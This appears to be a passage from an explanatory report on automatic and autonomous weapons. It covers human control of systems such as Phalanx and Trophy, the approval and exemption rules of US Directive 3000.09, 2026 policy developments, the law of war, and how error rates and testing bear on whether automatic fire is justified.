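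The study concludes that control has become "meaningless" partly because people cannot deliberate at such speeds. It also argues that control has become less meaningful over the decades, as each upgrade moved another task from the operator to the computer and armed forces came to see the operator's small remaining role as normal. Bode and Watts worry that this practice will undercut attempts to set a stricter standard in international law. They would require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, to know enough about the surrounding situation, and to be able to question the computer's choice and abort the attack.

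The six-second figure measures how fast a system can respond, not how much warning its operator gets from other radars. Much of the catalogue's information comes from manufacturers and the press, and the rules under which crews use the systems are mostly secret. Bode and Watts call their entries indicative and acknowledge that armed forces may not use all the automatic functions they own. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what the systems can do than of how much control operators have lost.

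Hawley's experience with Patriot crews supports the argument more firmly. He thinks people are very bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then intervening correctly, and that such a system is fully automatic in practice when its crew is badly trained. Official policy required "positive human control", but in his experience developers and users thought a "warm body" at the console was enough to meet this requirement.

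Defenders of these systems reply mainly that there is no alternative. Bode and Watts quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that the speeds and reaction times involved left "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. Hawley partly agrees. He thinks a mass ballistic missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who supervise too closely during one could hold the system back. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, said in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence seemed to be within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work within tight parameters, attack munitions and allow a human override.

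The British government made a stronger claim in 2014, when Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a human had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Either British crews were not using the automatic mode, or the government was counting the decision to switch it on as authorisation. If switching it on counted, the answer gave Parliament no assurance that anyone would look at a particular target before the gun fired.

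The shortage of time does not refute the complaint that the remaining supervision is weak, and official statements that exaggerate that supervision make the complaint more persuasive. A weak veto may be tolerable for a gun that covers empty sea, where the limits people set beforehand prevent most mistakes, but it is much less tolerable where those limits prevent fewer.

### From the open sea to the street

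Trophy, a system from the Israeli company Rafael, protects tanks against rockets and anti-tank missiles. Radar panels around the turret detect an incoming weapon, and a computer works out whether it will hit. If so, a launcher on the turret fires a burst of metal fragments to destroy it. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in half a second. No operator could veto the response in that time, so the crew controls the system mostly by deciding when to switch it on.

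Trophy's engagement criteria probably select the right target nearly every time, because little else flies at a tank the way a rocket does. But its fragments, or the explosion when they hit the rocket, can injure people nearby, including soldiers on foot, and checking the rocket's path does not show whether anyone is in the way. Rafael says the burst is narrow enough to keep this risk low. Infantry can also keep their distance, but in a town a tank relies on soldiers close by to watch the windows and doorways from which rockets come. Residents will not have been briefed on the danger. Bode and Watts left vehicle protection systems out of their catalogue but recommended further research on them.

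Guns that use AI to aim at drones raise similar problems around bases and cities. With the Israeli SMASH rifle sight, which the US Army ordered in 2025, the soldier marks a drone and holds down the trigger, and the computer releases the shot when it predicts a hit, so a person has still authorised the shot. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, which appeared the same year, is a turret that finds and tracks attack drones and aims a heavy machine gun at them. Its backers say it needs almost no human involvement. Such guns often rely on software that recognises drones in camera images. This helps with slow drones, which a minimum speed cannot separate from birds, but an officer can check a minimum speed far more easily than an image classifier.

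A person usually has time to approve a shot at a lone drone, and stray bullets are a greater problem on land than at sea. A heavy machine-gun bullet can travel more than 6 km, and ordinary ones do not self-destruct. Commanders nevertheless face pressure to act quickly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the US defence secretary told officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The reported instructions are not specific to automatic guns, but they could make it harder for an officer to delay using a gun while somebody works out where its bullets will land.

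The open sea suits automatic fire because few objects there behave like a missile, airliners keep to known routes and most shots that miss fall into the water. The upper atmosphere suits it even better, since no airliner flies as high or as fast as a ballistic missile. In a street, an attacker and a bystander may be a metre apart. Civilians on foot carry no transponders, nobody can reserve a corridor for them, and speed and heading do not show whether a running man is attacking or fleeing. These differences depend more on the surroundings than on the weapon, so a Patriot battery beside a busy airport may have more in common with the tank in the street than with the frigate at sea.

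## Taking the weapon through approval and legal review

An automatic gun has to be approved for naval use before a captain can choose its firing sector or time limit. In the United States, approval is governed by Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Some weapons need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. Most anti-missile guns don't need these officials' approval, but they still have to go through testing and a legal review.

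### The flow chart

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive includes a flow chart to help officials decide which weapons need the senior review. The chart applies when somebody proposes formally developing or fielding a new autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or a modified version of an existing one. Formal development begins once engineers have finished a preliminary design and reduced the main technical risks. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations, so a prototype used only in experiments has not been fielded.

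The chart asks four questions, and a yes to any of them exempts the weapon:

1. Is the weapon only meant for semi-autonomous use, or is it substantially the same as one that senior officials have already approved?
2. Does it fire only at materiel targets, under an operator's supervision, to defend a crewed vehicle or vessel or a staffed base against time-critical or saturation attacks?
3. Does it fire only at materiel targets, under an operator's supervision, to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
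4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, for instance by jamming a drone's radio?

If every answer is no, the weapon goes to the senior officials. If they refuse, the chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field it.

An earlier approval no longer covers a weapon when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A software update could therefore require a new review even if the hardware stays the same. The directive sets no threshold for how large a change must be.

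The directive also does not define "time-critical". The same gun might face a missile seven seconds away, which plainly qualifies, and a lone drone eight minutes away, which probably does not. The directive deals with this by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, so an officer who routinely left the gun on automatic against single slow drones could be breaking the policy.

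The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is looser because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. An automatic gun on an uncrewed boat could be exempt from senior review even if its operator had several minutes to approve each shot and there was no crew to protect. This is hard to reconcile with the usual justification for automatic fire, that people will die if the weapon waits. The rule still limits the gun to materiel targets and requires an operator who can stop it.

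### What the senior officials verify

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports them. Their checks differ between the two stages:

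| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations of the controls, training and procedures have shown that they can |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the period and area its users intend, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate check |
| Harm to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk | No separate check |
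| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance, and programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a final review |

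The officials must also check that any AI in the weapon follows the department's ethical principles. Before fielding, they check that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off.

Officials check the risk to bystanders and friendly forces separately at the design stage but not before fielding, when they would have test results to judge it by. They could still raise the risk then as a question of testing or law. Most of the checks also depend on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", and the directive sets no numerical limit on errors, so two careful officials could disagree about the same evidence.

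### Three invented weapons

The first invented weapon is a gun on a crewed frigate that fires by itself at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can stop it. It is exempt from senior review because it defends a vessel with people aboard, its targets are materiel, and the attacks leave little time. If the navy later wanted the gun to fire automatically at small boats, the limit to materiel targets would not prevent this, because a boat is materiel even with people in it. To keep the exemption, the navy would have to show that the boats posed a time-critical or saturation threat, which is easier for twenty speedboats closing at once than for one boat that has ignored a radio call.

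A turret on a military base is harder to classify. It shoots down drones automatically, and its cameras can also recognise people approaching the fence. If it can select people and fire at them by itself, it fails all four questions and needs senior review. Loading it with rubber bullets would not exempt it, because the exemption for non-lethal force covers only non-kinetic effects on materiel targets. The directive does not ban the turret, and the three officials could still approve it.

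Now suppose that a guard must choose each person before the turret fires, while the drone mode stays automatic. Each use resembles one that is exempt from review, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. The turret's developers might argue that the drone mode, its only autonomous one, is exempt as base defence. The text does not clearly settle the question, so a sensible programme office would ask the working group, which advises on whether a weapon needs review. The office should probably also explain what prevents someone from changing a setting so that the turret fires at people automatically.

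The last weapon is a drone that flies to an area, searches for armoured vehicles and attacks any that match its stored images. Its targets are materiel, but it does not defend anything, so it needs senior review even if an operator can call it off. A version that might look identical from outside would be semi-autonomous and exempt if it could attack only vehicles that an operator had individually picked.

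### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. Its exemption from senior review covered supervised automatic weapons that defended crewed platforms and bases, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". This phrase limited the exemption, so a weapon that selected people had to go through senior review. People sometimes misread it as a ban on machines that choose to kill people. The phrase lasted for a decade, since the only amendment in that time, recorded in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), updated titles and references.

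The 2023 version drops the phrase and limits the exemption to "materiel targets". Weapons that select people still need senior review. The new exemption is slightly narrower because "materiel" means equipment, whereas the old one covered any target that was not a human. Neither version deals clearly with people inside a target. A gun that selects a crewed aircraft has not selected a human in the directive's sense, even though the attack may kill the pilot.

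In other respects, the 2023 text widened the exemption. The old text covered the "onboard defense" of crewed platforms, which suggests a ship defending itself. The new text adds networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from what it protects. For example, one warship's missiles can defend another crewed ship, or a launcher can defend a base several kilometres away. This helps the defenders, but the weapon then covers a larger area, and its operator may know less about the traffic near the place under attack. The new text also added the protection of uncrewed vehicles.

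The 2023 directive no longer states the 2012 rule, described earlier, that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets by themselves if they lose contact with the operator. A drone that began choosing its own targets when jammed would now have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review unless one of the other exemptions applied. Without an explicit design requirement, this safeguard depends on somebody classifying the drone correctly.

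The senior review became more detailed. Officials now check the area where a weapon operates as well as the time it takes, and they must consider the risk to non-targets. But the 2012 text said that testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text says it will provide "sufficient confidence". The newer phrase is more accurate, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war, but it also sets a lower standard.

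Breaking Defense reported that the revision ran to 24 pages, up from 15, and added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. That is fair for the document as a whole, but the revision would have made a real difference to a programme building automatic defences for uncrewed boats.

### What an exempt weapon still has to pass

The exemption removes one layer of approval, but the directive's section on testing still covers every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it. The frigate's gun must therefore go through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and further tests when its software changes. The navy must certify that its operators are trained to use judgment. Military lawyers must review the weapon against domestic and international law, and the people who use it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

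Officials must also write down why they consider a weapon exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. If the weapon later fires at the wrong target, investigators can find out who classified it as exempt and why.

The loss of the senior review still matters because the navy, which wants the frigate's gun, does much of the checking itself, and officials from outside the service have fewer chances to object. The main independent check is DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, which approves test plans for the largest programmes and any others it chooses to oversee. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

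There is also some evidence that programmes do not always follow the rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The finding concerns the AI guidelines in general, so it does not show that anyone fielded an autonomous weapon without the approval it needed.

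### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". Any one of the four officials who carry out the reviews may request a waiver. For example, a military that suddenly faced a new kind of drone could field the vehicle-hunting weapon without waiting for both approvals.

The 2012 waiver expressly left the requirement for a legal review in place. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, but it applies only to the senior review. Elsewhere, the directive requires each military service to carry out a legal review, and it also requires testing. On a careful reading, a waiver lets the department skip the step at which senior officials confirm that the lawyers have finished, but the lawyers must still do the work. An official in a hurry might take the missing exception to mean that the legal review can be skipped too.

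The directive does not say how long a waiver lasts. Congress has since passed a law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, that requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, and part of it may be classified. Because the deadline runs from the date of the waiver, the committees might learn about a weapon after it has been in use for several weeks.

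### Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies for these weapons, but called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns the weapons raise. The organisation wants an international treaty with binding prohibitions. The directive contains none, and the Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

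The criticism is strongest on the directive's legal status, because the department wrote the policy and can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive part of it. The directive also makes the base turret that fires at people harder to approve but gives no reason for refusing it. As written, however, the checks are more than a formality, and a programme that could not show how its weapon behaved under jamming ought to fail them. The public has little way of knowing how strictly officials apply them.

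The Pentagon's public account of its position has been confusing. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department ensured "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and referred to Directive 3000.09. The directive contains no such requirement. Horowitz, who worked on its 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, had already complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials kept citing a rule that did not exist.

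Like Colonel Pelini's remark in 2021, the official's statement could be true if "in the loop" includes activating the weapon, but most people would take it to mean that somebody approves each attack.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House wanted the update to allow for rapidly changing AI while respecting the chain of command. The memorandum also required military AI in general to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

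The memorandum does not say whether a person should authorise each use of force. It counts a system as controllable if people can watch what it does and correct it when necessary. This is weaker than the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, whose operator must be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A system that people could correct only after its first mistaken attack might still meet the memorandum's definition. But the memorandum does not require the Pentagon to copy its definition into the directive.

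Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the deadline would encourage haste. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz was less alarmed. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he described the memorandum as mostly continuing existing policy and thought an update made sense, although its merits would depend on its substance. He also doubted whether people would trust the administration to follow its own language about accountability.

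A search in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no public text of an updated directive. It is therefore unclear to outsiders whether the Pentagon issued one or what, if anything, changed. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the committees don't have to publish what they learn. The Pentagon published both earlier versions, so withholding a new one would break with past practice. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the latest public version available for classifying a weapon.

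The Pentagon has meanwhile pressed ahead with the weapons themselves. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans to bring the department's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027.

NSPM-11 also affects a check outside the directive, which is a company's ability to refuse military use of its AI. Earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the models were not reliable enough. Hegseth responded by ordering the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that any autonomous weapon ran on such a model. The dispute was about who could refuse. The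 memorandum now leaves that decision with the government by telling agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on.

### The Senate's proposal for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing senior review into law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive. It would make the phrase more specific by requiring weapons to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. A separate clause deals with nuclear launches.

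A strict reading of the supervision requirement could rule out weapons like the Harpy, which nobody can watch or recall for much of an attack. The requirement would not make a person authorise each shot, so the frigate's gun could keep firing automatically. NOTUS noted that the bill did not explain what human judgment would look like. The list does specify what the machine must provide, but a bored operator with excellent controls could still approve everything or miss an important track.

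The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its Republican majority accepted text that largely followed a bill from two senior Democrats. In its less detailed version, the House committee told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. The Arms Control Association said the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress.

A search in early December 2026 found no enacted version of the Senate provisions, and the bill's exact stage is unconfirmed. The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. In the memo that Vincent obtained, dated 30 November, the Pentagon was still considering what to do if Congress did not pass legislation for its new command, which suggests that Congress had not settled at least that part.

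### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

American lawyers reviewing a weapon must consider the law of war, which binds commanders whatever the directive says. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the relevant duties most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as customary law. The protocol defines attacks to include violence in defence, so these duties cover a gun that only returns fire.

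The duty of distinction requires the attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The frigate's engagement criteria work well for this if only missiles can meet them, and poorly if an airliner can too. For the drone that hunts vehicles, a tank is a military objective by its nature, but whether a pickup truck is one depends on its use. Distinction is harder for the base turret, because a soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target, even though the soldier's uniform and rifle may look the same as they did a minute earlier.

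Proportionality forbids an attack if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. With an automatic weapon, a person normally has to make it at activation, for every engagement the weapon might begin. This may be simple at sea, where there may be no civilians within reach. Somebody who sends the drone to watch a road for four hours has to judge without knowing whether a bus will be beside the tank when the drone attacks.

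The duty of precaution requires the people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful. What is feasible depends partly on time, so the lawyer reviewing the weapon needs to see the engineers' time budget. An officer with eight minutes can call an aircraft on the radio, and may therefore be legally required to. Seven seconds is too short for a radio call, so the precautions have to come earlier, in the choice of sector, criteria and period of automatic fire.

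An attack is especially difficult to cancel if the weapon has no radio link. If new information shows that a convoy is carrying refugees, the operator cannot recall the drone. Before launching, the commander would need either strong grounds for thinking that such a change was unlikely or a drone that could detect the change itself.

A weapon review cannot settle in advance whether every use of a weapon will be lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers might approve a frigate's gun for use at sea and attach conditions to its use near an airport, but the captain would still have to obey the law whenever the gun was used.

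### The Red Cross, Britain and NATO

The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the existing duties need new rules to support them. Its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on using any autonomous weapon against people. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, if people supervise them effectively and can intervene in time. It also suggested using them only where there are no civilians.

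The frigate's gun could probably satisfy these rules. The Red Cross would prohibit the turret that selects people, whereas the Pentagon would send it to three officials for approval. Whether the drone could satisfy the rules would depend on where it flew and how predictably its software recognised vehicles. The Red Cross approach gives clearer answers than the American one, but it rules out some weapons before anyone has tested whether they could be used lawfully. A government that expects an enemy to field such weapons may be unwilling to accept that.

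British policy allows the level of human control to vary. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. This describes an automatic Phalanx more clearly than the 2014 assurance to Parliament that a human had to authorise its fire. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2023 that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

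NATO does not approve weapons for its members. Its 2021 AI strategy commits them to lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability includes appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy, like the British policy, does not set a rule on whether a person must approve a particular shot, so each member decides for itself.

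### The UN talks and the November 2026 statements

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for them. Since 2023 a group of government experts has had the task of drafting elements of a possible agreement. Much of its discussion has been about banning weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulating the rest.

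The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that arranged further talks in New York, with 3 against and 15 abstaining. Such resolutions do not bind governments to any limit on weapons. The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

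The experts' mandate ran up to the convention's review conference in November 2026, where governments were due to consider the group's work and what should follow it. The outcome is unconfirmed. Even if the conference decided to open negotiations, governments would still have to agree on a treaty text and ratify it.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed the subject in Shenzhen that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found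 no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses instead of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

The statements would matter more if the two governments had said what control requires. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China called a weapon unacceptable only if, among other things, it could not be stopped once started. American policy treats the decision to deploy a weapon as an exercise of human judgment. On either view, a captain who switches the frigate's gun to automatic in the morning has kept a human involved, and neither government would have to change how the gun works.

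## Measuring how often the system is wrong

Before officials approve an automatic weapon, they need to know how often it will be wrong. The Department of Defense's directive sets a standard without giving a number. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". The qualification is fair, because a weapon that never fires to avoid hitting an airliner cannot stop a missile. The directive also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the Pentagon expects somebody to choose figures.

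The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how common real attacks are, and how much a person's approval would have helped, so setting one rate for every weapon would make little sense.

### Two kinds of error

A wrongful engagement occurs when a weapon attacks something it should not, such as a friendly jet. A missed attack is a real threat that the system or its operator fails to stop. Designers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. For example, software that needs more evidence before it marks a track as hostile will spare more friendly aircraft but let more missiles through.

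Accuracy, the share of all objects that the system classifies correctly, does not show this trade-off. Suppose a weapon's radar tracks a million objects, of which 100 are hostile. The software flags 99 of the hostile objects as targets and wrongly flags 1,000 of the others, so it classifies about 99.9% of all objects correctly. Software that flagged nothing would miss all 100 hostile objects, but its accuracy would be higher, at 99.99%.

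Testers therefore need to report two rates. The detection rate is the share of hostile objects that the system flags, which is 99% here. The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, which is 0.1% here. A manufacturer that reported only the detection rate could make a very inaccurate weapon look perfect, because a system that flags every object has a detection rate of 100%.

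### How the base rate changes the answer

An officer looking at a flagged track wants to know how likely it is that this particular object is hostile. That depends on the two rates and also on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are real threats. If b is the base rate, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance q that a flagged object is hostile is:

q = b·t ÷ (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

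For a system with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the results per million objects are:

| Base rate | Hostile objects flagged | Other objects flagged | Chance that a flagged object is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

The software is the same in every row. If 1 object in 10,000 is a missile, a gun that fired at everything the software flagged would attack about ten harmless objects for each missile. If half the objects are missiles, it would attack a harmless object in about one of every thousand engagements.

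The crew can change the base rate considerably. A gun left on automatic while the ship sails past a busy airport will detect almost nothing but harmless traffic. If the captain switches it on only after a launch warning, and only towards an empty stretch of sea, a large share of what it detects may be missiles. Firing sectors and time limits are useful largely for this reason. However, the captain has to estimate the base rate in advance, and a crew that wrongly expects an attack will overestimate it.

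### When removing authorisation lowers the expected loss

Whether the weapon should wait for a person depends partly on q, the probability that an object flagged by the software is hostile. If the weapon fires automatically, it attacks flagged objects whether or not they are hostile. For each flagged object, the expected loss from wrongful engagement is therefore (1 − q)·L(wrongful), where L(wrongful) is the harm done by one wrongful engagement.

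If the weapon waits, the person stops a share s of the wrongful engagements, which leaves an expected loss of (1 − q)·(1 − s)·L(wrongful). But waiting adds a chance d that a real attack gets through, either because the decision comes too late or because the person mistakes a missile for something harmless. This increases the expected loss by q·d·L(missed). Attacks that would get through under both policies add the same amount to each, so they cancel out.

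Automatic fire has the lower expected loss if:

(1 − q)·L(wrongful) < (1 − q)·(1 − s)·L(wrongful) + q·d·L(missed)

Subtracting the first term on the right from both sides gives the rule:

q·d·L(missed) > (1 − q)·s·L(wrongful)

The left side is the expected cost of waiting for approval, and the right side is the expected harm that approval prevents. Suppose that d is 0.3, s is 0.5, and 200 lives are at stake either way, aboard the warship or aboard an airliner. For each flagged object, the comparison is:

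| Chance that the object is hostile (q) | Expected lives lost by waiting | Expected lives saved by approval | Better of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 59.4 | 1 | Automatic fire |
| 0.625 | 37.5 | 37.5 | No difference |
| 0.09 | 5.4 | 91 | Human authorisation |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 99 | Human authorisation |

The time budget gives a rough value for d. In the earlier example of ten missiles and one officer, the officer could not decide on six of the missiles in time. If the ship had no other way of stopping them, d would be about 0.6. Against a lone drone eight minutes away, d is close to zero, say 0.01. Suppose the object is either a drone that would kill five people or an airliner carrying 200. If s is still 0.5, automatic fire has the lower expected loss only if q is above 99.95%.

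The value of s has to come from experiments on human reviewers, and it may be well below 0.5. If it were zero, approval would prevent no harm, and the rule would favour automatic fire even at a q of 0.01. But the rule compares only two ways of using the weapon, so somebody first has to establish that using it is better than leaving it off. If an immediate shot always stops a real missile, automatic fire at a q of 0.01 leads to 198 expected deaths per flagged object, compared with 2 if the gun is left off.

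An average value of q can also mislead. Suppose that a gun flags 900 fast objects, of which 99.9% are hostile, and 100 slow ones, of which half are. Overall q is about 95%, so with the same values for d, s and the losses, the rule favours automatic fire for the whole group. For the slow objects alone, however, requiring approval is expected to lose 30 lives through waiting and save 50. The crew should therefore keep authorisation for the slow objects, which also give it the most time.

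The rule counts only expected losses, so a policy that passes it can still break the law of war.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a system completes n independent trials without failing, testers can take 3/n as a 95% upper limit on its failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a system with a chance p of failing in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing all n without a failure, and that chance is below 5% if p is larger than about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%. A single failure in the 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

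To show a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, testers would need to present the system with about 3,000 harmless objects and see no wrongful flags. To show a detection rate above 99%, they would need to present about 300 hostile targets and see no misses. Three hundred is a large number of target missiles, since one of the US Navy's largest tests of this kind used four at once. Navies therefore rely heavily on simulation to estimate the detection rate, and the estimate is reliable only if the simulated missiles behave like real ones.

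The amount of testing needed also depends on the base rate. Suppose a navy wants q to be at least 99% and already knows that the detection rate is 99%. If half the objects will be hostile, a false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough, and a test on 300 harmless objects with no wrongful flags would support it. If 1 in 10,000 will be hostile, the false-alarm rate has to be below one in a million, which takes a test on about three million harmless objects, again with no wrongful flags. A crew that activates the gun only during attacks can therefore justify automatic fire with far less evidence than one that leaves it on all year.

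A navy could easily collect data on harmless objects by sailing with a gun such as Phalanx in manual mode and recording every recommendation to fire that it makes about ordinary traffic. But three million tracks may contain less information than three million independent ones would. If the same airliner passes the same ship every morning for a year, the navy has 365 tracks but has learned little more than it knew after the first week.

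### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n limit applies if the weapon will face the same mixture of conditions in use as in the trials. An enemy will try to change that mixture. Suppose the software fails against one type of decoy in a thousand. Random trials will probably miss the weakness for a long time, but an enemy who finds it could then use that decoy in every attack, raising the failure rate from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The directive requires trials against an adaptive enemy, which help with the countermeasures that testers can think of.

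Conditions also change without any action by an enemy. If a navy moves a gun from the open sea to a harbour, the base rate falls because there is more harmless traffic, and the false-alarm rate may rise because some of that traffic resembles a threat. The monitoring that the directive requires helps only if somebody recognises, before the weapon makes a mistake, that a change matters.

A software update may make earlier trial results unreliable. The directive requires further tests to check that an update has not degraded "critical safety features", and provides for extra tests of any new operating state if the Pentagon's testing office asks for them. It does not require developers to repeat every earlier trial. That is reasonable for conventional software, because engineers can often show which functions a change cannot affect. It is harder to justify for a system that has learned from examples,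 because retraining it to recognise a new drone may change how it classifies helicopters it was already trained on.

Updates may also come quickly. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy in January that aims to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Running 3,000 trials in that time would mean 100 a day and leave no days to fix anything. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The strategy covers AI throughout the department and does not mention Directive 3000.09, so it does not by itself relax the tests for weapons, but it does put pressure on the people who run them.

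Weapons that run the same software can fail together. If testers run 30 scenarios on each of 100 guns, they have 3,000 trials of the motors and barrels, which differ slightly from gun to gun. They have only 30 trials of the software, because every gun will respond to the same scenario in the same way. If no trial fails, the upper limit on the software's failure rate is therefore about 10%, not 0.1%. In wartime, a hundred copies of a program may all misidentify the same aircraft on the same day, whereas a hundred officers will make different mistakes at different times.

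### Limits that other engineers use

The directive requires weapon designers to follow the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a general standard for system safety. The standard lets hardware engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability, but does not allow this for software on its own. *MIL-STD-882E* states that the probability of a software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", in a passage reproduced on the website of LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools.

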